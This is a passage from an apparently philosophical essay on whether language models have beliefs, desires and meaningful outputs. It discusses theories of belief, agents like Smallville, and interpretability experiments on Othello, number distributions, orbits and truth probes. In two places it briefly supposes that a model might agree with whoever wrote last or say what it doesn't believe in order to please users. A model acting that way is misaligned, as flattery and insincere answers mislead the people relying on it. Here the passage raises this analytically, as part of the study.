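For dispositionalists, believing something means being disposed to behave and react in certain ways, whatever the internal machinery. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something if, given her desires and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even a simple program trained by reinforcement learning could meet this generous standard, provided it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. To believe that Mill Lane is closed, the delivery model would need to avoid it for other vans and addresses as well, and to mention the closure when someone asks about delays.

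Schwitzgebel's version is stricter, because the dispositions that make up a belief include tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, as well as to act and think in certain ways. Someone who believes the bridge is closed will tend to say so, to infer that the other bridge will be busy, and to feel surprised when a car drives across. A system with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. If the delivery model says and infers the right things but feels nothing, then on Schwitzgebel's theory it is at most a borderline case.

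According to a parallel theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If that is right, a model without feelings doesn't want the van to arrive, however cleverly it gets round obstacles.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to both theories. A person might act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. And if advanced aliens made contact, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that people would be confident about the aliens' beliefs only because they assumed the aliens had experiences. The example doesn't settle whether that reply is right, but it fits most theories of belief, which have not treated consciousness as necessary for belief.

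### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson also look to behaviour, but they ask how well an observer can make sense of it. Dennett held that any system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing neither what a stranger's words mean nor what the stranger believes, and has to work out both together from the stranger's speech.

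The obvious worry is that people can interpret almost anything as having beliefs and goals. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, respond that a good explanation should predict accurately, cover a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently, and be easy to use. An apple's "desire to fall" is easy to use but predicts very little, because the only evidence that the apple wants to fall is that it falls. A friend's desire for coffee predicts much more, including that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. An explanation in terms of atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict her trip to a café.

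They think language models are more like the friend than the apple. Tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, and it may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining these answers by the training data and the weights would be correct but far too unwieldy. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history gives much the same predictions quickly. The method also works for some errors. If the model adds, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about Lu, attributing the belief to it would no longer help predict them, and if it did this on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

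Dennett counts a system as a believer only when talk of beliefs explains its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. This also rules out ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that turned users' remarks back into questions. Describing ELIZA as a table of stored responses predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it, even though it might fool someone for an hour. A thermostat doesn't qualify either, because a description of its mechanism explains its behaviour at least as well as talk of beliefs.

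An interpretationist would therefore test the delivery model by assuming that it believes the bridge is closed and wants the parcels to arrive, then predicting what it will do when the council posts an update, when a customer asks about a delay, or when the notice is worded differently. How consistently models behave under such tests is an empirical question. Representationalists think this approach leaves out something essential, because it would count two systems that behave alike as believers even if only one of them contained anything that represented a bridge. Interpretationists accept this consequence. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to each other while being badly mistaken about what was going on in people's bodies.

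### Agents that keep a diary

Choosing between these theories may be unnecessary if some systems already satisfy most of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is true of what they call language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored text describing the agent's observations, goals and plans.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 around the model behind the original ChatGPT. Each agent begins with a written backstory that describes its job, relationships and goals. The program adds descriptions of what the agent observes to a file. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws more general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise when something unexpected happens. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited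 every resident to invite them and ask what activities they would like, then worked their answers into the plans.

This behaviour tends to bring about a successful party given what the agent has recorded about the town, as Stalnaker's definition requires. An interpretationist could also attribute the goal of a party to the agent, because without it little would connect one conversation to the next. The agent seems to meet Fodor's conditions too, since the sentences in its file can be true or false, they affect what it does, and common sense is a good guide to how. Fodor thought that people think in an internal language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that the internal language of these agents is English. They concede that, on Schwitzgebel's account, an agent without experiences would be only a borderline believer. A theory that defined belief by the detailed organisation of human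 psychology might exclude the agents altogether.

The argument is persuasive about behaviour but weaker about representation. The developers of Smallville wrote the program so that certain sentences would function as memories and others as goals, so it is unsurprising that they do. The sentences are also true or false only because they are in English, which assumes that a model's sentences mean what they appear to mean. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that the whole system of model, files and program has beliefs, and a model answering questions in a chat window has no such files unless a developer adds them.

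### Representations found, dispositions in doubt

Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote that argument, is more cautious about language models themselves in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a later paper with Levinstein. Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory explains belief and desire through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue from experiments on the insides of networks that language models meet the conditions philosophers have placed on representation, such as carrying information and affecting behaviour, and so have internal representations. They leave open whether models also have the dispositions to act.

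Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that language models lack dispositions to act because they only produce text. Developers have connected language models to robot arms, and a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but as responder it was willing to accept less after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest strategic thinking about other players. It could equally be a simpler effect of having the earlier round in the model's text, since any numbers there can influence the next one.

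Coding agents have since provided better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a test fails. It is easy to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting the program to run. Goldstein and Levinstein raise several doubts about the description:

- The user sets the agent's goal, so the desire seems to depend on the instruction.
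- Each session starts afresh, without a lasting stock of beliefs.
- Pretraining, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's request all influence behaviour, and they may not add up to one coherent set of aims.

The first two doubts seem less serious than the third. A courier doesn't choose the addresses either, but she still wants to find them. People with severe amnesia have beliefs, and many products now carry notes from one session to the next. But if the influences on a model conflict, there may be no answer to what it is trying to do. In the delivery case, the operator may have told the model to save fuel, the customer may have asked for speed, and training may have made it prone to agree with whoever wrote last.

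Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a system that uses various means to reach one goal. They suggest two possible explanations. Each conversation could create a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in the poem from yesterday's conversation. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could produce all the different answers, with the model sometimes saying what it doesn't believe.

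If researchers decide what would have pleased the user only after they see the model's answer, a goal of pleasing the user explains that answer no better than a desire to fall explains why an apple drops. For the goal to explain more, they would have to use what they know about a user to predict how the model's answer will change. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes.

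Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an argument based on Grace Helton's view that people can only believe what they are able to revise. Helton reasons that anyone who has a belief is obliged to change it when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. A model might seem unable to revise anything, because developers normally fix its weights after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can change its answers within a conversation. If the dispatcher tells the delivery model that the bridge has reopened, the model can send the next van over Mill Lane although no weight has changed. By Helton's standard, then, a model could have beliefs that last as long as the conversation, even if whatever it stores permanently in its weights doesn't count as belief.

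### Do a model's sentences mean anything?

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think the model's statement "The Mill Lane bridge is closed" is no evidence of what it believes, even though it looks like the most direct evidence. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. They also argue that language models can't have such intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing.

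Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, even though the others' reading would make it true. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant. They then extend the point to all words. They argue that any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only the speaker's attitudes determine which language's conventions apply. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" might mean a car's luggage compartment if they are speaking British English, but footwear if they are speaking Canadian English.

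The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. A speaker has an implicit belief about what words mean if she has internal units that correspond to those words and vary systematically with their meanings. Her implicit intention lies in how these units lead her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these implicit attitudes. They argue that the tokeniser splits text for efficiency, without regard to units of meaning, and that the model gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. They add that a transformer would process protein sequences or brain scans in the same way, so nothing in its processing marks the data as language.

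The claim about "bat" is true of the embedding, but the vectors that later layers compute at "bat" can be quite different after "cave" and after "cricket". Those later vectors might contain the kind of units that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, and researchers can test whether they do and whether they affect the output. The word "bridge" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the control room of a ship. If a particular pattern in the delivery model led it both to write "bridge" and to keep vans away from a river crossing, it would be hard to deny that the model had an implicit intention by their own definition.

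Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar link between meaning and intention but argue in the other direction. They argue against a version of Gopnik's comparison of language models with libraries and print. In this version, a model's words have meaning in the way that a photocopy's words do, because people meant something by the originals. They think this view can explain even new sentences, provided that the model recombines familiar words in a way that depends on its training text being intelligible, but that it can't easily explain a new name for something.

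When asked to pick a real historical figure and give facts about that person under an invented name, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the example works only if nobody in the training data had used it for him. In a stronger version, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the model produced them.

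Perhaps the meaning comes from some other person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who gave feedback in post-training.** A base model, which had no such feedback, could probably do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its names would seem to refer just as well.
- **The user.** A program that generated prompts at random might hit on the same request by accident, with no user intending anything.
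- **The reader.** If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

A model with beliefs, desires and intentions could introduce names the way people do. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that models have these attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand them. They admit that someone could instead deny that the new names refer to anything.

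Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably give that answer. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence, a reader would see a meaning in it. They call this ersatz meaning, which depends on pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply directly to the photocopier comparison but don't discuss new names. They imagine a community whose texts look exactly like English but mean something very different. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether the text is intelligible.

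Readers would think "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre whether or not any intention was behind the name, so the example is weak evidence for intentions. Coding agents routinely invent function names and use them many steps later, but the programming language itself ties each name to its function. Better evidence would come from finding what inside a model links a new name to the thing it names.

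Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and explains how people can learn from them anyway. Users take part in make-believe with the text as a prop, treating it as something a speaker has said, much as a child treats a doll as a baby. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA, the chatbot he had programmed, he feared she was deluded. Mallory thinks she could have imagined a therapist while knowing that ELIZA was a program. Make-believe can also convey facts, as when someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. A dispatcher could likewise learn that the bridge is closed by imagining that the model told her so.

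This kind of fictionalism covers a chatbot's sentences but not its network. Mallory limits it to the chatbots of the time and treats the contents of neural networks as a separate matter, since a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing. Make-believe can explain what the dispatcher learns, but it explains little about the detour, because a van directed by the model goes north whether or not anyone imagines a speaker.

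### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for describing such cases without first choosing a theory of belief. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes the bridge is closed. He defines quasi-desires the same way. Interpretationists hold that a quasi-belief is a belief, but people who disagree can still use the term.

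Researchers who disagree about belief can use the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" to describe the same results. They can report that a model quasi-believes a bridge is closed, measure how many of its quasi-beliefs persist when prompts are reworded, or check whether further training changes its quasi-desires. They can also ask, as Chalmers does, what has these states, such as the network or the character it presents.

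One could object that this only postpones the question. A representationalist who learns that the delivery model has a quasi-belief still doesn't know whether it has a belief, and if the standard for interpretation is loose, thermostats have quasi-beliefs too. How much this matters depends on why we ask. A company that wants its parcels delivered only needs to know about the model's quasi-beliefs. But some philosophers think that a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, and they would need to know whether the model really has desires before saying that a failed delivery was bad for it.

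Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical possibility, that models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite answer to whether the ordinary concepts apply to them. People would then have to decide how to extend those concepts, and the evidence in the table would help with that decision but not settle it.

| Theory | Evidence that the model believes the bridge is closed | Evidence that it wants the van to arrive |
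|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state stands for the closed bridge, and altering it changes both what the model says and where it sends vans | An internal state stands for the van's arrival and guides the choice of route |
| Dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | The model acts as if the bridge is closed across many tasks and wordings | It finds another way whenever a route fails |
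| Dispositionalism with experience (Schwitzgebel; the pleasure theory of desire) | It also draws the right inferences and has experiences such as surprise | It is disposed to feel pleasure when the van seems to have arrived |
| Interpretationism | Assuming the belief predicts new behaviour accurately, widely and more easily than other explanations | Assuming the goal predicts how the model will respond to new obstacles |
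| Fictionalism about chatbots | The sentence alone is no evidence; the theory leaves internal states to other methods | A statement such as "I want to help" is no evidence either |
| Quasi-belief | One can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, which shows a quasi-belief only | One can interpret its behaviour as aimed at arrival, which shows a quasi-desire only |

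## Do activation vectors represent the world?

A representationalist would decide whether the delivery model believes that the Mill Lane bridge is closed by looking inside the model for something that represents the bridge as closed. The activation vectors are the obvious candidates, but a vector is a list of numbers, such as 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, and numbers are not in themselves about bridges. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with patterns of firing in the brain, and they have several theories of what gives an internal state its content. Neural networks are unusually good for testing these theories because researchers can record every number a network computes and change any of them.

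### Where content might come from

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that the bridge is closed only if, given the state, the bridge is certain to be closed. Goldstein and Levinstein note that others require only that the state make the closure more probable. By that standard, activation vectors represent a great deal, and probably too much. The vectors that the delivery model computes from the council's notice carry information about the bridge, but also about the notice's length and its writer's spelling habits. A theory of content has to explain why a vector is about one of these things and not the others.

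One suggestion is that a representation shares the structure of what it represents. The dots on a map stand for towns partly because the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of places to Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. When they projected the resulting vectors in a suitable way, the places fell into roughly the positions they have on a map of the world. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network in 2023 on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and found that it maps the numbers onto a circle and adds them there. But many things can share one structure. Four points in a square could stand for four towns or four chairs round a table, so shared structure alone can't determine what a vector represents.

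According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends partly on its history. A toad has a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved this state because it helped toads catch flies, and on these theories that is why it represents such objects. If the state occurs when no such object is there, it has failed to perform its function, and the toad has misrepresented its surroundings. Goldstein and Levinstein think training can play the same role as natural selection. Both processes determine what counts as working properly, although mutations are random and training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

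That seems right, but it leaves open which job training selects for, since pretraining rewards only the prediction of text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that their makers have constructed, and don't directly represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related worry, that nothing in a text-only model responds directly to bridges or cats. A fall in air pressure both moves a barometer and brings on a storm, and the barometer represents the storm although neither causes the other. A vector could likewise represent a bridge through text that people wrote because of the bridge. The barometer example shows only that an indirect connection can be enough. Whether a particular vector is about the bridge or about what people tend to write after "Mill Lane" depends on how the network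 uses it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. According to Shea, explanations that appeal to representation work when a system contains items that meet two conditions. The items must be related to the world in a way the system can use, such as by correlation or correspondence, and they must interact in internal processes that help it perform a task. Researchers can check each condition.

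### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out how. She proposes that a pattern of activation vectors represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

1. The vectors carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. A vector can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

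Harding speaks of a pattern because a single vector carries no information by itself. It is informative only as one of the many vectors that the network computes for different inputs, just as swimmers can learn something from a flag on a beach only because on other days it isn't flying. If she is right, nobody could find the content of a thought vector by examining it alone.

Researchers test the first condition with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the property from the network's vectors. They run the network on many inputs, record the vectors at some layer, label each input with the property, train the probe on these examples, and test it on new inputs. The probe's average penalty on the new inputs gives a minimum for how much information the vectors contain about the property. If the property is a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally common, the initial uncertainty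 is ln 2, or about 0.69, on the same logarithmic scale as the pretraining penalty. If the probe's average penalty is 0.20, the vectors reduce that uncertainty by at least 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. A better probe might show a larger reduction.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network itself uses the information. The ink on a shopping list might tell a detective which pen the shopper owns, but the shopper ignores the ink when choosing butter. A powerful enough probe can also learn to derive the information itself, because any vector that preserves the whole input contains, in a sense, everything that follows from it. Researchers therefore often use only linear probes, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. A linear probe can't derive much, but it can still pick up information that the later layers don't use.

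To test whether a model uses the information in its vectors, researchers have to edit the vectors and see how its output changes. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If its vectors represent the subject as singular, and the model uses this information, then erasing it should leave each word with a probability of perhaps 50 per cent. If the edit instead produces 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", the model has changed its output but still treats the subject as singular. The edit must also leave everything else in the vector unchanged, which is hard because one vector carries information about many properties. If an edit meant to remove grammatical number also scrambles the grammar of the sentence, a worse prediction doesn't show that the model was using number.

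Harding's third condition is that a vector can misrepresent, and she tests for this by checking whether correcting the vector also corrects the model's output. She imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher edits the vector so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model now accepts the sentence, the vector had misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions but drops this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation needn't mention error. That may be true of representation, but a belief can be false, so anyone who wants to show that vectors amount to beliefs will need the third condition.

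No experiment meets these standards perfectly, because nobody can check every way later layers might use a vector. Harding accepts that the evidence will always be a matter of degree.

### Othello

The best-known attempt to go beyond probing came before her paper. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the board game Othello, and Goldstein and Levinstein use these experiments as a case study. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The training data were lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", with no rules and no picture of a board. The lists don't record changes in a square's colour, which can happen several times in a game. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

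The network learned to predict legal moves in Othello. To test whether it had merely stored examples, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network did equally well on those games. The researchers then trained probes to recover from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

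Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used these vectors, because the probes might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from a record of the moves. They edited the vectors to change the state of a square, ran the remaining layers, and looked at the predicted moves. The predictions changed to match the edited board and included moves that would have been illegal on the real one. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network had therefore been using those vectors to work out which moves were possible.

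This is strong evidence for Harding's second condition and some evidence for her third. The edits made the vectors misrepresent the real board, and the network then made the mistakes one would expect. Harding's own test would be to find a case where the network made an illegal move without interference, correct the vector, and see whether the illegal move disappeared.

A probe's results also depend on how the researcher describes the board. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues compared the usual description, in terms of black and white, with one that swaps the colours according to whose turn it is. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary probes give different results for the two descriptions, although each can be worked out from the other. So a probe may fail only because the researcher described the board in the wrong terms. The paper also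 cites a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules rather than one coherent procedure. This is compatible with the editing result, because a network can build a usable representation of the board with such rules, although one would expect the representation to fail where none of the rules applies.

Othello is a small world with fixed rules, and this network learned only Othello. In general language models, interventions have shown that vectors that encode grammatical number and some factual associations affect the output. More recent work has looked at how these models represent things they are uncertain about.

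### A curve of probability estimates

An ideal predictor of the coin tosses described earlier would track the probability that the coin was biased. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire looked for that kind of tracking in Llama 3.2, a later model from Meta. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell curve, and recorded its probabilities for the next number. After about a hundred numbers, these probabilities closely matched that curve. The researchers gave the model no instructions about bell curves and did not change its weights.

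In this work, a "belief" is a probability estimate, specifically of the mean and spread of the numbers. This is a much less demanding notion of belief than the ones philosophers debate.

The estimates form smooth curves inside the network. When the researchers kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the vectors in the second-to-last layer lay along one curve. When they kept the mean at 500 and varied the spread, the vectors lay along another. Probes could tell nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy in the earliest layer and 99 per cent in the last. The researchers then gave the model a thousand numbers with a mean of 300 and switched abruptly to a mean of 700. The model's estimate of the mean soon followed. Its estimate of the spread first rose sharply, much as a person might become less confident after a surprise, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

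Sarfati and colleagues then tried to steer the estimate. The usual method moves partway along a straight line from the average vector for a mean of 300 to the average vector for a mean of 700. The vectors lie on a curve, so the midpoint of the line isn't on it, just as a straight tunnel between two distant cities runs below the surface of the earth. The model steered this way produced numbers centred on 500, but spread much too widely. When the researchers moved the vector along the curve instead, the mean shifted to 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

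So the vectors carry the estimates, and the model uses them, but it is less clear what the vectors represent. As in the coin example, they track the process behind a piece of text, as Ruyant would expect, and nothing in the experiment connects that process to anything else. The vectors are still more than a record of the tokens, because two lists with the same mean and spread may have almost no numbers in common and yet have nearly the same vectors.

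### Good predictions from poor maps

Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues doubt that good predictions are a sign of a good internal model. In a 2024 study, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe briefly, they tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation, using measures inspired by the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the mathematics of formal languages. Roughly, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are allowed after both. If two lists of directions end at the same junction, for example, the same turns should be possible next. A model that allows a left turn after one list but not the other doesn't have a coherent map, even if the turns it suggests are usually legal. Models that did well on existing tests varied in how coherent they were by this standard.

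Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of such tasks are a kind of grammar, which makes some moves well-formed and others not. Someone who wants to know whether prediction leads to a grasp of physical causes needs a different example. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues uses planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

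F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also applies to many problems that have nothing to do with the shape of orbits.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. The training data came to 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

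To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers made a hundred small datasets whose answers were simple functions of a system's masses, positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network further on each dataset and looked at how it filled in the rest. A network that relied on those quantities should be able to work out the other answers from them, as a physicist can. But the copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

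They also trained the network to predict the force itself. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. With a larger set of 10,000 systems, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The task was possible, because the same software found Newton's law every time when the researchers used a simple method with direct access to the true masses and positions.

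The Othello results in the same paper are harder to square with the earlier ones. This time the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a hundred labelled games, and measured two things:

- **Respecting the board:** how often the network gives the same label to two games that lead to the same board.
- **Distinguishing boards:** how far it avoids giving matching labels to games that lead to different boards.

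On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer that had never processed a game before the test scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not helped the first transformer use the board for the new task, and it did worse on the second measure. For some other kinds of network, this learning raised the first score but lowered the second.

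The networks seemed to keep the information about the board that mattered for predicting moves. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. A network trained to draw the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

The results of Li's edits and Vafa's tests are compatible. The edits show that a network uses information about the board to predict moves, and the tests show that it doesn't automatically use that information when it learns a new task. Networks that scored better on the tests also learned more easily to judge, for example, which player had more discs on the board. The scores therefore predict something practical, even though a defender of representation could fairly say that learning arbitrary labels from a hundred examples is an odd requirement, and that further training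 may disturb the vectors in question.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied to the planet experiment in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026). They think the way Vafa's team presented the data caused much of the failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly learned this, because a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its embeddings. A network that doesn't represent distances reliably is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

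Tokens don't necessarily prevent this, since Llama 3.2 also has a separate token for every whole number up to 999, and its estimates still formed smooth curves. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that fewer intervals and more training data each improved the map of positions.

Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates of orbits as ordinary numbers, with random noise added during training to make it robust. A network that could use the last hundred positions still didn't learn Newton's approach. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the force with only about 0.9. When the network could use only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 compared with about 0.9.

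The arithmetic of motion suggests why. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line, which the first two terms describe. A network given only two positions has to compute the last term, which depends on the force, but a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse also gave better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy did not favour the Newtonian method when both were available.

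This weakens one reading of Vafa's result, that a network without Newton's law has learned only a collection of tricks for predicting orbits. Kepler had a real model of the planets without any idea of gravitational force. However, the reply used simpler orbits, with a single planet and one size of time step, and its evidence for forces and ellipses comes only from probes. By Harding's standards, this shows that the vectors carry the information but not that the network uses it. The reply also doesn't show that the two-position network would apply what it had learned about force to a new kind of problem, which is what Vafa's team had asked for.

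Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have "robust" internal representations, which seems too strong. Some networks do contain partial models of some domains, such as the squares of an Othello board or the mean of a list of numbers, and editing experiments show that these models guide the output. But how much a network represents seems to depend on what helped it predict, and it may not use those representations for other purposes. A belief normally has wider uses, so a representationalist could credit the delivery model with a belief about the bridge only if the same vectors guided its route as well as its words.

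## Do models represent statements as true or false?

If the delivery model believes the council's notice but not a novel in which the bridge is closed, something inside it should differ between the two cases. The difference might be an internal tag that marks a statement as true or false, which the model uses to work out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that if researchers found such a tag, it would make sense to attribute beliefs to large language models (LLMs).

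Researchers look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on them. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model can't be paid, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

### Building a truth probe

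The usual tool is a probe trained on statements that people already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a particularly simple kind on Meta's Llama 2 models:

1. Write many simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the vector at one layer and one position.
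3. Average the vectors for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the direction from false to true.
4. To score a new statement, multiply its vector by this direction, number by number, and add up the products. A score above the halfway point between the two averages counts as true.
5. Test the probe on other topics and on sentences that contain "not".

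Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose the position for their probes. They gave a model a text that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing the vectors at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, made the model much more likely to answer "TRUE". Those vectors seemed to sum up the whole statement, so they trained their probes there.

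Even a perfect score on the test statements wouldn't show that the direction represents truth. Suppose each of a model's vectors had only two numbers, and a researcher trained a probe on the first four statements in this table.

| Statement | Vector | True? | Commonly said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (6, 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Cows eat grass | (4, 6) | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | (2, 0) | No | No |
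| Cows eat granite | (0, 2) | No | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | (1, 7) | No | Yes |

The true statements average (5, 5) and the false ones (1, 1), so the direction is (4, 4). The halfway point, (3, 3), scores 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 24, and any statement that scores higher counts as true. If the researcher had sorted the statements by whether people commonly say them, the groups and the direction would have been the same, so these four statements can't show which property the probe picks up.

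The myth about brains scores 4 × 1 + 4 × 7 = 32, so the probe counts it as true. If the researcher adds it to the training set as a false statement, the average of the false statements moves to (1, 3) and the truth direction becomes (4, 2). The myth now scores 18, just below the new halfway score of 20, so the probe counts it as false. Sorting the five statements by whether people commonly say them gives a different direction, roughly (2.7, 4.7).

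Researchers can use a common myth to distinguish truth from what people commonly say, but not from what scientists accept or what anyone can easily check online. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties like these will nearly always coincide with truth in the training data, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled.

### Searching without labels

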